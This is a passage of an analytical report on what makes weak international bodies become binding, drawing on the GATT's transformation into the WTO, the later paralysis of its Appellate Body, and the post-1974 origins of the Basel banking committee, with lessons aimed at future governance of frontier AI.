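# What turns weak international bodies into strong ones: dominant-power backing, crises or expert secretariats

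## What hardening means and the three proposed causes

International bodies are standing arrangements through which governments cooperate. A minority of them gain a good deal of power as they age. One example is the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, whose members signed the Helsinki Final Act in 1975. The Act contained moderately precise commitments, but the members specified that it could not be registered with the United Nations as a treaty, so it created no legal duties. By 2000 the conference had become an organisation, the OSCE, with a High Commissioner on National Minorities. The Commissioner's formal task was to prevent conflict, but Abbott, Keohane and colleagues note in *The Concept of Legalization* (2000) that the office also pressed governments to respect legal norms.

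There are three competing explanations for why some bodies make this sort of change and most do not. The first is that the United States, or the G7 group of large rich democracies, wanted it. The second is that a crisis exposed a gap in the rules, and the third is that an expert staff widened its own remit. The answer matters for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Someone who wants a strong international body for it should lobby Washington if the first explanation is right, prepare a text to propose right after a disaster if the second is, or pay for good staff now if the third is.

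### Obligation, precision and delegation

A body hardens when its rules become more binding or more precise, or when it gains more power to monitor, judge or enforce. Abbott and colleagues call this hardness "legalization" and measure it on three scales.

Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds a state. Article 24 of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations is near the top of this scale because it makes an embassy's archives inviolable at all times and in all places, with no conditions. Treaty drafters can weaken a duty in many ways without removing it. The charter of the International Monetary Fund requires members only to "endeavor" to follow certain economic policies, and the UN climate convention lets each party take its own national priorities into account. Obligation is weakest in texts like the Helsinki Final Act, whose signatories expressly deny any intention to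 be bound.

Precision is how little room a rule leaves for reasonable disagreement about what it requires. "Do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour" is more precise than "do not drive recklessly". National legal systems handle vague rules well because courts interpret them case by case. Most areas of international relations have no such court, so the state that owes a vague duty usually interprets it for itself. For example, the labour agreement attached to the North American Free Trade Agreement required its parties to "provide for high labor standards", and a government was unlikely to admit failing to do so.

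Delegation is the degree to which third parties may interpret and apply the rules. It is measured on two scales. For disputes, the scale runs from political bargaining through mediation, non-binding arbitration and binding arbitration to a court. For making and carrying out rules, it runs from a forum for talks, through confidential monitoring and then monitoring with publicity, to binding regulations and central enforcement. Even the seemingly small step from confidential to public monitoring gives a government that cares about its reputation a reason to comply.

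The ozone regime shows how to score a change. The Vienna Convention of 1985 was a binding treaty, so Abbott and colleagues score it high on obligation. It scores low on precision because most of its commitments were general or only encouraged action, and low on delegation because no independent institution supported them. Two years later the Montreal Protocol set detailed, binding rules on ozone-depleting substances, which raised precision from low to high and left the other two scores unchanged. The parties later added a procedure for handling non-compliance, which still falls short of judgment by a third party but appears to have had some effect on behaviour. A simple high/low score misses that addition, which is a good reason to use the finer ladders when tracing a body over time.

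Adding the three scores together would be a mistake, because a high score on one scale can mean a low score on another. A very exact rule leaves a third party little to decide, so, as *The Concept of International Delegation* observes, high precision can indicate low delegation. Governments use exact rules to limit delegation. At the Rome conference of 1998, which drew up the charter of the International Criminal Court, the United States argued for exact definitions of every crime to avoid giving the court broad authority. Vague charters, by contrast, leave staff room to write rules of their own. The World Bank has issued detailed policies on environmental assessment and indigenous peoples, which legally bind a borrower once a loan agreement includes them.

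The scales also don't measure how much a rule demands or whether states obey it. A body can harden and still fail at its job, because a binding, precise rule may demand very little and states may ignore a demanding one. Rules can also soften, and Abbott and colleagues cite the change from fixed to floating exchange rates as an example.

*Measurement of International Authority (MIA)*, another measure, by Marks, Hooghe and colleagues, rates 76 organisations between 1950 and 2010 on delegation and on pooling, which is roughly how far members decide jointly instead of each keeping a veto. It works well for organisations with charters and voting rules, but probably less well for bodies that have neither.

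### Informal bodies, and why states like them

Bodies without charters or voting rules are common, and several important cases of hardening began with one. *Cooperation under Autonomy* (Vabulas and Snidal, 2020) defines an informal intergovernmental organisation as a high-level association of three or more states that meet repeatedly and share explicit expectations, but have no treaty or secretariat (permanent staff). The G7 and the Missile Technology Control Regime both fit this definition. Abbott and colleagues score the G7 low on all three scales. The Regime's 35 members follow a common export policy for a precisely specified list of equipment, though they have no legal duty to do so.

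Vabulas and Snidal found 149 such bodies from 1815 onwards. In *Preferences, Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, Roger (2016) also counts bodies with a small secretariat if their founding agreement is not binding. He found 31 active in 1975 and 179 in 2005, when they made up about a third of all intergovernmental organisations. A later dataset, *The New Terrain of Global Governance*, also shows a share of one-third.

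States mostly choose informal bodies on purpose. An informal body lets them act together while keeping their autonomy, is quick to set up and easy to adjust, and leaves few written records. These advantages matter most where the stakes are highest. Vabulas and Snidal report that 32% of informal bodies deal with security, compared with 4% of formal ones.

Roger doubts that the nature of the problem explains whether states choose a formal or an informal body. Organisations that handle the same problem in different regions, such as money laundering, often differ in how formal they are, which should not happen if the problem determined the form. He instead explains the choice by domestic politics in powerful states. Regulators who are independent at home prefer informal bodies because these preserve their freedom abroad, and politicians use them to get around domestic opponents. When governments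 disagree about the form, the more powerful ones get their way. His statistical analysis of organisations that states created between 1950 and 2005 gives some support to the problem-based view and considerable support to his own.

Both views give reason to doubt that strong bodies emerge naturally from crises or from American interest. If states like informal bodies because they act fast, an urgent, system-wide crisis may well lead them to create another one instead of a stronger rule. And if power determines what form a body takes, a dominant state may use its power to keep the body soft.

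The record partly supports this. Of the 149 bodies in Vabulas and Snidal's data, 94 were still purely informal in 2017, 19 no longer existed and 36 had become more formal. Among those 36, 21 added a secretariat, four adopted a treaty and 11 did both. Becoming fully formal took over 20 years on average, and the Inter-American System of States took 122 years to become the Organization of American States. These figures understate how many bodies will eventually formalise, since the 94 still informal were only 19 years old on average. Even so, any particular informal body will probably stay informal for its first couple of decades.

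Many formal institutions were once informal, as Westerwinter, Abbott and Biersteker write in *Informal Governance in World Politics*, but informal bodies do not inevitably become formal. Vabulas and Snidal add in *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)* (2011) that some participants use an informal body to block a formal one whose decisions they would dislike.

Formalising and hardening overlap but are not the same. A new secretariat raises delegation somewhat but may leave obligation unchanged. Rules can also become much more exact without a treaty. The Basel Committee of bank supervisors, for example, issues standards that have no legal force of their own and relies on national authorities to implement them.

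### How to tell the three causes apart

Most negotiations have a powerful state, a recent crisis and a busy staff in the background, so the presence of any of these proves little. Each explanation has to predict evidence that a historian could find in the archives if the explanation were true and would probably not find if it were false.

One proposed cause of hardening is sponsorship by a dominant power. A dominant power is a state, or a small group such as the G7, whose market or military weight lets it reward joining and punish staying out. It sponsors a body when it uses money, threats or political capital to strengthen it. Approval alone is not sponsorship. If sponsorship caused the hardening, the sponsor's files should contain early drafts that resemble the final text. The records should also show dated offers and threats, over market access or aid for example, and reluctant governments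 changing their votes after receiving them. The timing of the negotiation should follow the sponsor's domestic politics. Explicit threats may be missing where the dominant power has go-it-alone power, meaning that it can build a new regime without the others, who then join although they preferred the old situation. The end of the GATT, the post-war trade agreement, is the usual example. A strong rule that the dominant power resisted or tried to dilute would count against sponsorship.

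Backing from a great power can also enlarge a body without hardening it. The United States launched the Proliferation Security Initiative in 2003 to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction. Its membership had grown sevenfold by the time Vabulas and Snidal wrote, but it still had no legal status, no secretariat and no headquarters.

A shock is a sudden event, such as a bank failure or an attack, that exposes a gap in existing rules. Reform within months or a few years of a shock is only weak evidence that the shock caused it. Bodies take decades to harden, and most decades contain several crises, so almost any reform will come soon after one. The evidence is stronger if the new rule fits the gap that the event exposed, and if governments that had opposed such a rule dropped their opposition after the event, preferably with internal papers recording why. A nearly finished draft from before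 the crisis is evidence against the shock as the cause, since somebody was already working on the reform for other reasons.

Mandate expansion by a secretariat leaves different evidence. One sign is a staff paper that proposes the new power before any member government has asked for it, followed by the same wording in the members' decision. Staff may also start doing something that governments authorise later or never object to. The High Commissioner on National Minorities appears to be a case in which practice moved ahead of the mandate. Who commissioned a paper matters more than who wrote it, because secretariats draft most documents, often at the request of a powerful member rather than on their own initiative.

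The staff explanation is also limited because, for bodies that start without staff, it can at best explain how they harden after they acquire a secretariat. Informal bodies in Vabulas and Snidal's sense have no secretariat, and acquiring one is by far the most common way they formalise (32 of the 36 did so). A body's own staff cannot have caused the decision to create the secretariat they work for. Officials lent by another organisation could have pushed for it, since members of informal bodies sometimes borrow administrative help from a formal one.

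### Necessary, sufficient, or a matter of timing

Archives often show evidence of all three causes at once. For example, staff may already have a proposal written when a bank collapses and the American treasury secretary starts making phone calls. In such cases, it helps to ask what kind of cause each one was.

A cause is necessary if no body hardens without it, so one body that hardened without it refutes the claim. A cause is sufficient if every body that has it hardens, so one body that had it and stayed soft refutes the claim. A timing cause affects only when a body hardens. Suppose ministers have a text ready and the votes to pass it in a year, but a scandal leads them to sign it within a month. The scandal only brought the rule forward by about eleven months. Different causes can play these roles in the same case. For example, sponsorship might be necessary while the shock affected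 only the date.

Bodies that hardened can show whether a cause was necessary, but testing whether it was sufficient requires looking at bodies that had the cause and did not harden. Histories of famous institutions rarely mention those. The G7, for example, has brought together the United States and its richest allies since the 1970s and has met through several financial crises, yet it remains informal. A powerful membership and repeated crises are therefore not sufficient for hardening. The example does not settle whether *sponsorship* is sufficient, because a dominant power can belong to a body for decades without doing anything to strengthen it.

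Claims about timing are the hardest to establish because they depend on what would have happened otherwise. The best available evidence is a draft that was already gaining support before the crisis, or a similar body that took the same step without one. With only half a dozen cases, all the conclusions are somewhat loose. A single debatable judgment about who sponsored what can overturn one, and "necessary" is best read as "nearly always present, and hard to replace".

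The main cases come from trade, finance, security and the environment. The hardening date in the table marks a first major step, and most of these bodies changed again afterwards.

| Body or regime | Start | Hardening | What hardened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GATT, later the World Trade Organization | 1947 | 1995 | Delegation: from what was in effect non-binding arbitration to binding rulings with an appeal tribunal |
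| Basel Committee on Banking Supervision | 1974 | 1988 | Precision: a common minimum ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets |
| Financial Action Task Force (money laundering) | 1989 | 2000 | Delegation: from members reviewing each other to a public list of uncooperative jurisdictions |
| International Atomic Energy Agency | 1957 | 1997 | Delegation: wider access for inspectors in states that accept it |
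| Ozone regime | 1985 | 1987 | Precision: detailed controls on named substances |
| UN climate convention | 1992 | 1997 | Obligation and precision: binding numerical emission targets for developed countries |

The time from start to hardening ranges from two to 48 years. The two environmental regimes hardened fastest. Both began as treaties that were already legally binding but lacked detail, so their negotiators had less left to do than bank supervisors, who had no treaty.

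## The case for dominant-power sponsorship, from the GATT to the WTO

The GATT took the longest of the main cases to become strong, and it is the best evidence for the view that international bodies become strong through the backing of powerful states. The United States and the European Community (EC, the forerunner of the EU) secured its replacement by the World Trade Organization (WTO) with a plan to end guaranteed access to their markets for any country that refused the new terms.

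### Why a strong state would want strong rules

The oldest version of the view is hegemonic stability theory, which holds that an open world economy needs one dominant state, or hegemon, to keep it open. The economic historian Charles Kindleberger made the argument in *The World in Depression* (1973). In his account, the slump of 1929 became so deep and long because no country acted as stabiliser by keeping a market open for unsold goods, lending abroad when private lenders stopped, and supplying cash in a panic. Britain had done this before 1914 but could no longer afford to, and the United States was able to but unwilling. Every country benefits from a stable system whether or not it helps pay for it, so small countries leave the cost to the one country large enough to gain even if it pays alone.

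The political scientist Stephen Krasner gave the hegemon a more selfish motive in *State Power and the Structure of International Trade* (1976). He argued that open trade raises a hegemon's income and gives it leverage, because closing trade would hurt its smaller partners far more than itself. Krasner compared this theory with trade since the 1820s and found that it fully fitted only about half of the periods. Britain kept its markets open after 1900 although its lead was shrinking, and the United States stayed fairly closed between the wars although it already had the largest economy. He thought that states keep old trade policies until a large event forces a change.

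In *All Politics Is Global* (2007), Daniel Drezner replaces the single hegemon with the great powers in economic regulation, which he defines as the states with the largest internal markets, in practice the United States and the EU. He argues that effective global rules follow if, and only if, those two agree on a standard, whatever other governments or international staff may want.

Robert Keohane accepted in *After Hegemony* (1984) that American power had helped to build the post-war institutions, but he denied that they had to decline with it. Institutions give governments information about one another and a ready-made place to bargain. They are hard to create and fairly easy to maintain, so members may keep an institution that they could never have built. Keohane's objection concerns how institutions survive, so a body could still need a sponsor to become strong, even if it then outlives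 the sponsor's dominance or goodwill.

### Go-it-alone power in numbers

In Kindleberger's account, the hegemon benefits everyone, but Lloyd Gruber's *Ruling the World* explains how a strong state can get others to sign a treaty that leaves some of them worse off. An example with invented payoffs for a large and a small state shows how this works.

| Outcome | Large state | Small state |
|---|---|---|
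| The old situation continues | 5 | 5 |
| The large state builds the regime alone | 7 | 2 |
| Both join the regime | 8 | 4 |

The small state likes the status quo best. But the large state gets 7 by going ahead alone and only 5 under the status quo, so it will go ahead whatever the small state does. That ends the status quo, and the small state has to choose between staying out, which gives it 2, and joining, which gives it 4. It joins, and ends up one point worse off than before.

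The large state does not have to threaten anyone, because it would prefer building the regime alone to doing nothing. It doesn't have to compensate anyone either. The two payoffs total 12 when both states join, compared with 10 at the start, so the large state could give up one point to bring the small state back to 5. But that would leave the large state with 7, no more than it gets alone, so it has no reason to do it.

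Go-it-alone power requires both that the large state gains without the others and that exclusion hurts them. If the large state in the table got only 4 by going alone, it would rather keep the old situation, and the small state could hold out for better terms. If the small state still got 5 after being left out, it would decline to join for 4.

### The dominant power keeps the GATT soft

The GATT's drafters meant it as a stopgap, an early part of a planned International Trade Organization (ITO). *The Road from GATT to MTO* (Patterson and Patterson, 1994) explains that the ITO would have had a secretariat, voting rules and detailed procedures for disputes. Because the GATT was meant to be temporary, governments accepted it only provisionally and bound themselves "to the fullest extent not inconsistent with existing legislation". This suited the United States, which could keep some import duties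 and shipping rules that conflicted with the agreement. The ITO never came into being because the Truman administration stopped seeking congressional approval for it in 1950. In 1955 the United States opposed a milder proposal for an Organization for Trade Co-operation, and nobody else cared enough to pursue it.

American dominance was at its height in those years. The United States had drafted the agreement, and Steinberg (2009) estimates in *The Decline of Global Trade Negotiations* that the American economy made up about 65% of the combined GDP of the GATT's members. If dominance alone produced strong bodies, the GATT should have hardened then. But the hardening was still two decades away in 1973, by which time the American share had fallen below 40% and the EC's had passed 20%. Power at best made hardening possible, and a member with that power also had to want a stronger body.

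The GATT's weakness was clearest in how it handled disputes. A government that thought another had broken the rules had to consult it first, and could then ask for a panel of three to five trade experts. GATT members decided by consensus whether to set up the panel, adopt its report and authorise retaliation. The accused government was a member, so it could block each step. Members authorised sanctions only once in the GATT's history (Thompson 2010, *A Domestic Logic for International Delegation*). Still, governments settled many disputes under the procedure, and Robert Hudec, a trade lawyer whom Thompson cites, thought it worked with considerable success in its last decade.

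Another problem arose in the 1970s, when members negotiated side agreements on subsidies, dumping and other non-tariff barriers. Only some members signed each agreement, and several agreements had their own dispute procedures. The GATT's most-favoured-nation (MFN) rule obliges a member to give every other member its best terms, so members that had not signed an agreement might be able to claim its benefits without accepting its obligations.

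### Section 301 and the demand for binding rulings

Washington responded to blocked panels by punishing other countries on its own authority. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 permits the president, and in some cases requires him, to impose trade sanctions on countries whose practices American officials judge unfair. As the trade deficit grew in the 1980s, Congress came to think that President Reagan was using Section 301 too little. In 1988 Congress passed a provision nicknamed Super 301, which required the US Trade Representative, the government's chief trade negotiator, to list offending countries and made retaliation mandatory in some cases. Japan, India and Brazil were the first targets, in 1989.

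The reaction was furious. According to one GATT official, American trade laws took up 90% of the discussion at a council meeting in June 1989. Thompson reports that the EC effectively scuttled talks about its farm subsidies, then Washington's main concern, and that Brazil and India hardened their opposition to the rules the Americans wanted on services and intellectual property. The next year the Bush administration avoided naming any important trading partner, for fear of wrecking the negotiations.

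By then the United States and other governments both wanted binding rulings. Other governments wanted a tribunal where they could challenge Section 301. The Americans wanted to stop other governments from blocking cases, and Steinberg writes that they expected to do well because they thought the United States kept to the rules far better than others did. Section 301 had also made refusing a new system worse for other countries, since they would be left with the old GATT plus American sanctions.

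The United States' support for a tribunal is still puzzling, because a country with a huge market can win most bilateral trade fights, and in regional trade agreements the larger economies usually prefer weaker dispute procedures. Thompson explains the choice by the rivalry between the president and Congress. Presidents have to deal with the diplomatic damage from trade wars and are less inclined to extreme protection than Congress is. A binding tribunal gives a president a legal reason to refuse the most extreme demands and lets him present a complaint against another country as a defence of common rules. Domestic politics, which the previous section used to explain why powerful states choose soft bodies, may therefore also explain why the United States chose a hard one.

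Reagan's trade representative, Clayton Yeutter, wrote to Congress to oppose mandatory retaliation, and the retreat of 1990 shows that his successors also saw its drawbacks. But this is only circumstantial evidence of why the same officials wanted a tribunal. Thompson himself calls domestic politics a necessary but not sufficient part of the explanation.

The new system removed the veto by reversing the consensus rule. WTO members need a consensus to *stop* a panel from forming, a report from taking effect or a winner from retaliating. The government that stands to gain will practically never join such a consensus, so each step is close to automatic. Because no government could now block a bad panel ruling on its own, the negotiators added an Appellate Body of seven members, three of whom hear each case.

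Governments filed 269 complaints in the first eight years of the WTO's dispute system, compared with 535 in the 46 years of the GATT. Panels had ruled in 60 disputes by February 2002 and found a violation in 54 of them, according to *The Politics of WTO Dispute Settlement* (Garrett and Smith 2002). Governments had formally complied in 26 of the 30 completed cases that went to appeal and required compliance. The Appellate Body's first decision went against the United States, which complied with it.

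Powerful members still had influence, however. Garrett and Smith argue that the Appellate Body favoured powerful defendants wherever the law allowed several readings, because open defiance by the United States or the EU would have ruined its authority. Governments also avoided some disputes. The EU, for example, dropped a case against an American law on trade with Cuba after the United States threatened to ignore an unfavourable ruling. But even a tribunal that gave powerful states some leeway was much stronger than one whose rulings the losing side could veto.

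### How the Uruguay Round closed

The new dispute rules were part of a much larger package, which members negotiated in the Uruguay Round between 1986 and 1993. At the start they agreed to treat the results as a "single undertaking", so that each government would accept all of them or none. But a government that chose none would presumably keep its rights under the old GATT, including MFN access to the American and European markets. That option was attractive to many developing countries, which had kept their own barriers for decades while exporting on MFN terms.

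In 1991 the United States and the EC adopted a plan that their negotiators called "the power play". As Steinberg describes it, they agreed to withdraw from the GATT of 1947 and sign a new "GATT 1994", identical in substance but legally a separate treaty. Withdrawal would end their most-favoured-nation obligations to the other GATT members, and the new treaty would create such obligations only towards countries that accepted all the WTO's multilateral agreements, including several that most developing countries had previously refused. Patterson and Patterson quote Hudec's description of the bargain, in which rich countries obtained new concessions from developing countries by "agreeing not to destroy the market access they already have".

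The move from the GATT to the WTO closely matches Gruber's logic. Poorer countries were best off under the old system, which gave them access to rich markets with few duties in return. Signing every WTO agreement was worse for them than that, but better than losing guaranteed access to the world's two largest markets. The United States and Britain had done something similar on a smaller scale in 1987, when they agreed on bank capital rules between themselves before a wider group adopted any.

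Trade rounds have repeatedly opened with law-based bargaining and closed with power-based bargaining, according to Steinberg (2003) in *In the Shadow of Law or Power?*. In law-based bargaining, governments treat one another as formal equals, and because any member can object, the result has to leave everyone better off. When bargaining is power-based, strong states use leverage from outside the rules, and some members may end up worse off. Binding law is made at the close of a round, so it is the product of power-based bargaining even though every member formally consents. Steinberg thinks powerful states tolerate the consensus rule because it helps them learn what others want while they set the agenda.

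The signatures alone can't prove that developing countries lost out, since countries that gained from the package would also have signed. Some did gain. The Round provided for an end to rich countries' quotas on textile imports, for example, so a clothing exporter's payoff from joining may have been above 5. Patterson and Patterson, who finished their article before the Round ended, found no evidence that developing countries were trying to block the new organisation or win major changes to it. This is consistent with willing consent, but also with seeing no point in resisting. The better evidence of coercion is that many of them had rejected several of the agreements when they had a free choice, and that the Americans and Europeans had an explicit plan to remove that choice. The account of the plan comes from Steinberg, a former lawyer for the US Trade Representative.

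### Who asked for the organisation

Sponsorship explains the binding rulings and the terms of entry better than it explains the WTO as an organisation. The idea for the organisation owed most to John Jackson, an American law professor, whose study for the Royal Institute of International Affairs in London proposed an umbrella body to administer the GATT and its side agreements. The EC drew heavily on the study for a proposal in spring 1990. Canada proposed much the same thing at about the same time, hoping that a stronger institution would reduce the pressure for regional deals and unilateral sanctions. In October 1990 the United States made a more modest proposal for a GATT management board, which could then develop a plan for a successor.

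When a full text for a "Multilateral Trade Organization" appeared in December 1991, the United States was the only negotiating country to oppose it strongly. The United States feared that other members would outvote it and change its obligations without its consent. It suggested weighted voting, which the EC liked and developing countries rejected, and insisted that members interpret the agreements only by consensus. Eventually it proposed an alternative with a similar structure but no independent legal standing, which no other delegation had supported by the winter of 1993. The WTO was established in January 1995 as a full organisation, though it normally decides by consensus, as the United States had wanted.

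American resistance to the charter weakens the case for sponsorship but doesn't refute it. The dispute system strengthened the most, and the Americans were pushing for that. The EC, which did want the organisation, was also one of the two dominant powers. Drezner's version of the theory, in which the great powers have to agree, fits this better than an explanation based on the United States alone. Canada also had the idea for the organisation early, but its market was too small for it to impose the idea on anyone.

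For most of the GATT's life, its senior staff were an obstacle to making its rules more binding. Eric Wyndham White, its first head, believed that strict legal norms did not help governments negotiate tariff cuts. His successor, Olivier Long, also thought that legalism contributed nothing to freer trade, and approved of what he called "evolution through tolerance" of measures that broke the rules. A staff that wanted to widen its own mandate would have argued for stricter legal norms.

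Arthur Dunkel, who led the GATT during most of the Uruguay Round, had more influence on the result. In November 1990, the annex for an organisational agreement in the Round's draft documents was a blank page. On 20 December 1991, Dunkel put forward a 436-page draft of the entire package, including a complete charter for the new organisation. His staff had written compromises on key points where governments had not agreed, although press reports said that negotiators had settled at least 85% of the text themselves. The officials whom governments sent to work on the charter with the secretariat were often fairly junior and missed political problems that their seniors saw later. This suggests that the staff did a good deal to shape the charter and may have kept the Round alive. But the EC and Canada had asked for an organisation in 1990, so the staff was carrying out what powerful members wanted.

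No single shock matches the timing of the WTO's creation. The American trade deficit built up over years, and the number of trade bills in Congress peaked in 1985, eight years before the Round ended. Super 301 was more sudden and showed what the GATT could not prevent, but it was the dominant power's own act and came after the Round had started. The failure to conclude the Round in Brussels in December 1990, as ministers had planned, may have mattered most to the timing. The organisational annex was still blank, so if they had succeeded, they would probably have created no organisation then, or agreed to one only in principle.

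### The sponsor turns against the tribunal

Sponsors can change their minds, as the United States has also done by withdrawing from climate agreements. American officials had expected the Appellate Body to enforce the deals governments had struck. Few negotiators foresaw that it would make new law by filling gaps in the agreements and giving exact meanings to phrases the drafters had deliberately left vague. Steinberg's evidence for this includes interviews with two of the American officials involved. A few government lawyers worried at the time, and Senator Bob Dole proposed a commission to review the Appellate Body's decisions, but only twelve senators co-sponsored his bill and it never passed. By the time Thompson wrote, the United States had received more than twice as many adverse rulings as any other member.

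The United States first tried to change the WTO's dispute settlement system by negotiation. In the Doha Round, it proposed letting the parties to a dispute agree to delete language from draft rulings. Developing countries blocked this because it would have reduced the Appellate Body's independence.

The United States and the EC could no longer get their way as they had in 1991. By 2009 the EC had its own trade agreements with about 40 countries and the United States with 15, and Steinberg points out that these agreements contain MFN guarantees. If the two left the WTO to found a new body, those partners would keep their market access whether or not they accepted the new terms. In the example's terms, the payoff from staying out had risen from 2 to about 5. Developing countries had also learned to hold together by taking common positions on many issues at once, which made it harder to draw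 one country away with a concession on a single issue.

The United States and the EU both wanted a permanent ban on customs duties on digital products such as software downloads, but they did not get one that covered every WTO member. Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026) reports that members could not agree at a conference in Yaoundé, and that the temporary ban in force since 1998 lapsed on 30 March 2026. By May, 60 of the WTO's 166 members had agreed on a permanent ban among themselves. On Drezner's theory, agreement between the two largest markets should have been enough to produce a rule for everyone.

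Disabling the tribunal was much easier, because it needed nobody else's agreement. The negotiators had reversed the consensus rule for panels, reports and retaliation, but had kept it for appointments to the Appellate Body. Its members serve four-year terms that the WTO can renew once, so a single government can leave it without members by blocking replacements until those terms run out. St. James reports in *WTO Appeals Paralysis Weakens Global Agricultural Trade Enforcement* that the United States has blocked new appointments since 2017. In December 2019 the Appellate Body fell below the three members it needs to hear a case.

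The blockade has continued under presidents of both parties. In April 2026 the American delegation told members that its "fundamental concerns with WTO dispute settlement have not been addressed", according to USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026). On 25 September the United States blocked the selection process for the 100th time, according to McLoone's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* (2026).

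The main effect has been to bring back the loser's veto. A government that loses before a panel can appeal to a body that cannot hear the appeal, so the ruling never takes effect. Trade lawyers call this an appeal into the void. The head of the WTO's legal division had counted 25 of them by September 2026, including four in the previous year, according to the Mail & Guardian. The United States itself made such an appeal in February 2026, against a ruling on tax credits in its Inflation Reduction Act (Kanth 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*).

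Governments also seem to bring fewer cases than they used to. The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026) reports 55 new disputes as of October 2026. If that count starts when the Appellate Body stopped working, it comes to about eight a year, compared with more than 30 a year in the WTO's first eight years. The paralysis is a likely reason, although the number would probably have fallen somewhat anyway once governments had challenged the most obvious violations.

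Many WTO members have tried to keep binding appeals without American help. In 2020 some of them set up the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, whose participants take their appeals to arbitrators from a standing pool of ten. Cambodia's entry in September 2026 brought it to 62 members with 60.4% of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme*. The EU, China, Japan and Brazil belong. This is good evidence for Keohane, because the members are maintaining a function that its original sponsor has abandoned. But the arrangement covers only disputes among its members, and the United States has not joined.

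Howse (2026), in *The World Trade Organization After Trump*, is optimistic about the organisation as a whole. President Trump's recent tariffs disregard the ceilings the United States agreed to and the MFN rule, but Howse argues that the system has survived similar episodes. The United States threatened to leave the GATT in the 1950s over its farm policies, and in 1971 President Nixon put an extra 10% tariff on imports across the board. American goods imports are now only about a tenth of world trade, and other countries' retaliation outside the WTO's rules has so far been modest.

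Howse is probably right that the WTO will survive, but he sets a fairly low standard for survival. He counts the WTO's work as a forum for talks, a place to exchange information and a source of technical help, and the GATT did much of that without binding rulings. The WTO's rules are about as binding and precise on paper as they were in 1995, but delegation, the scale on which the GATT had hardened most, has softened. One member's refusal to agree to appointments was enough to cause this.

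The United States is also using Section 301 again. On 24 November 2026, WTO members considered Brazil's request for a panel on additional American duties that followed two Section 301 investigations (WTO, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*, 2026). If a panel rules in Brazil's favour while the Appellate Body is still empty, Washington can block the ruling by appealing to a body that cannot hear the case.

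## The case for crises, from bank failures to the Basel capital rules

Even Krasner, who emphasized the role of a dominant power, thought that states give up old policies only after a large event. The second explanation is that such events, usually crises, are the main reason weak international bodies become strong. Bank supervision is the best example. In 1974 the main banking countries had no common rules for international banks. By 1988 they had agreed on how much capital these banks must hold, and most of the steps toward that agreement followed a bank failure or a debt crisis.

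### Why change might come in bursts

Institutions resist change partly because firms and officials have adapted to the existing rules and may lose from new ones. A stricter rule also costs money immediately, while the accident it might prevent is hypothetical. In an international body, several members can usually block a proposal as well. A reform can therefore stall for decades even when specialists know it is sensible.

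Political scientists have several names for the moments when this resistance gives way. Capoccia and Kelemen, in *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007), define a critical juncture as a fairly short period in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect the outcome. Afterwards, the new arrangement becomes as hard to change as the old one was. Baumgartner and Jones, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), use the term "punctuated equilibrium", borrowed from evolutionary biology, for long periods of stability broken by sudden change. They explain the pattern by how much attention a subject gets. While a subject looks technical, a small circle of specialists runs it and few others care. A disaster brings in politicians, who have no stake in the specialists' arrangements.

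John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) adds that a disaster is not enough to change policy. Kingdon studied how subjects reach the top of the American government's agenda and described three "streams" that run largely independently. Problems come and go, specialists work on their favourite solutions whether or not anyone has asked for them, and the political mood shifts with elections and public opinion. A policy window opens when somebody can join the three, and it usually closes soon because attention moves on or people believe they have dealt with the problem.

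Applied to international bodies, the argument has four steps:

1. A shock hurts people who have the power to change the rules.
2. They blame the rules, rather than bad luck or a few crooks.
3. Somebody has a proposal ready that seems to address the fault.
4. The members who could block the proposal accept it before attention fades.

The fourth step is the hardest to take internationally, because a crisis in one country may change minds there without changing any other government's position. The theory works best for shocks that hit all the important members at once, or that frighten those who were not hit.

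### Two bank failures and a new committee

Herstatt, a small German bank, lost heavily by speculating in foreign currencies. The German authorities closed it on 26 June 1974, when the banking day had ended in Germany but it was still morning in New York. Other banks had already paid Herstatt in German marks and did not receive the dollars they were due in return. Franklin National Bank of New York had begun to collapse in May, and its failure was one of the two largest American bank failures since the Great Depression. In July the London subsidiary of an Israeli bank failed too, and it was unclear whether the British or the Israeli authorities were responsible for it.

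That September, the central bank governors of the Group of Ten (G10), a group of rich countries, set up the Basel Committee at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel, where they met regularly. In a press release, they promised more exchange of information between central banks and, "where appropriate", tighter rules on banks' foreign exchange positions. According to *How Banking Crises Drive Capital Regulation*, the committee's first chairman, George Blunden of the Bank of England, was more ambitious in his private notes, writing that the main aim was to help ensure that banks stayed solvent and had enough cash.

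The Committee had no treaty and scored low on obligation, precision and delegation. The shock of 1974 therefore produced another informal body, as one would expect if states value such bodies for their speed.

The Committee's first agreement, made in 1975 and later known as the Concordat, divided the supervision of banks' foreign offices between the home and host countries. It aimed to leave no office unsupervised. The home authority took the main responsibility for the solvency of branches, which are legally part of the parent bank, and the host authority took it for subsidiaries, which are separate companies. This division addressed the gap that the Israeli bank's failure had exposed, but the Concordat was only guidance and left much open to dispute.

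One such argument followed the 1982 collapse of Banco Ambrosiano of Milan. Much of its foreign borrowing had gone through a holding company in Luxembourg. The Italian authorities refused to cover the holding company's debts, and the Luxembourg authorities did not regard it as a bank they had to supervise. In 1983 the Committee revised the Concordat to make the home authority responsible for supervising a banking group as a whole. A host authority that thought the home supervision inadequate could now restrict the bank's local operations or refuse to let it in.

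The revision fits the crisis theory well. It came within a year of Ambrosiano's collapse and addressed the gap the collapse had exposed. The solution also already existed, as Kingdon would predict. The Committee had proposed in 1978 that supervisors use accounts covering a whole banking group, and the Groupe de Contact, an informal group of supervisors from EC countries, had discussed the idea since 1972. But the revision was still guidance, and it mainly asked governments to watch their banks more closely, which was much easier to agree on than a rule that forced banks to raise money.

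### Expertise without a rule

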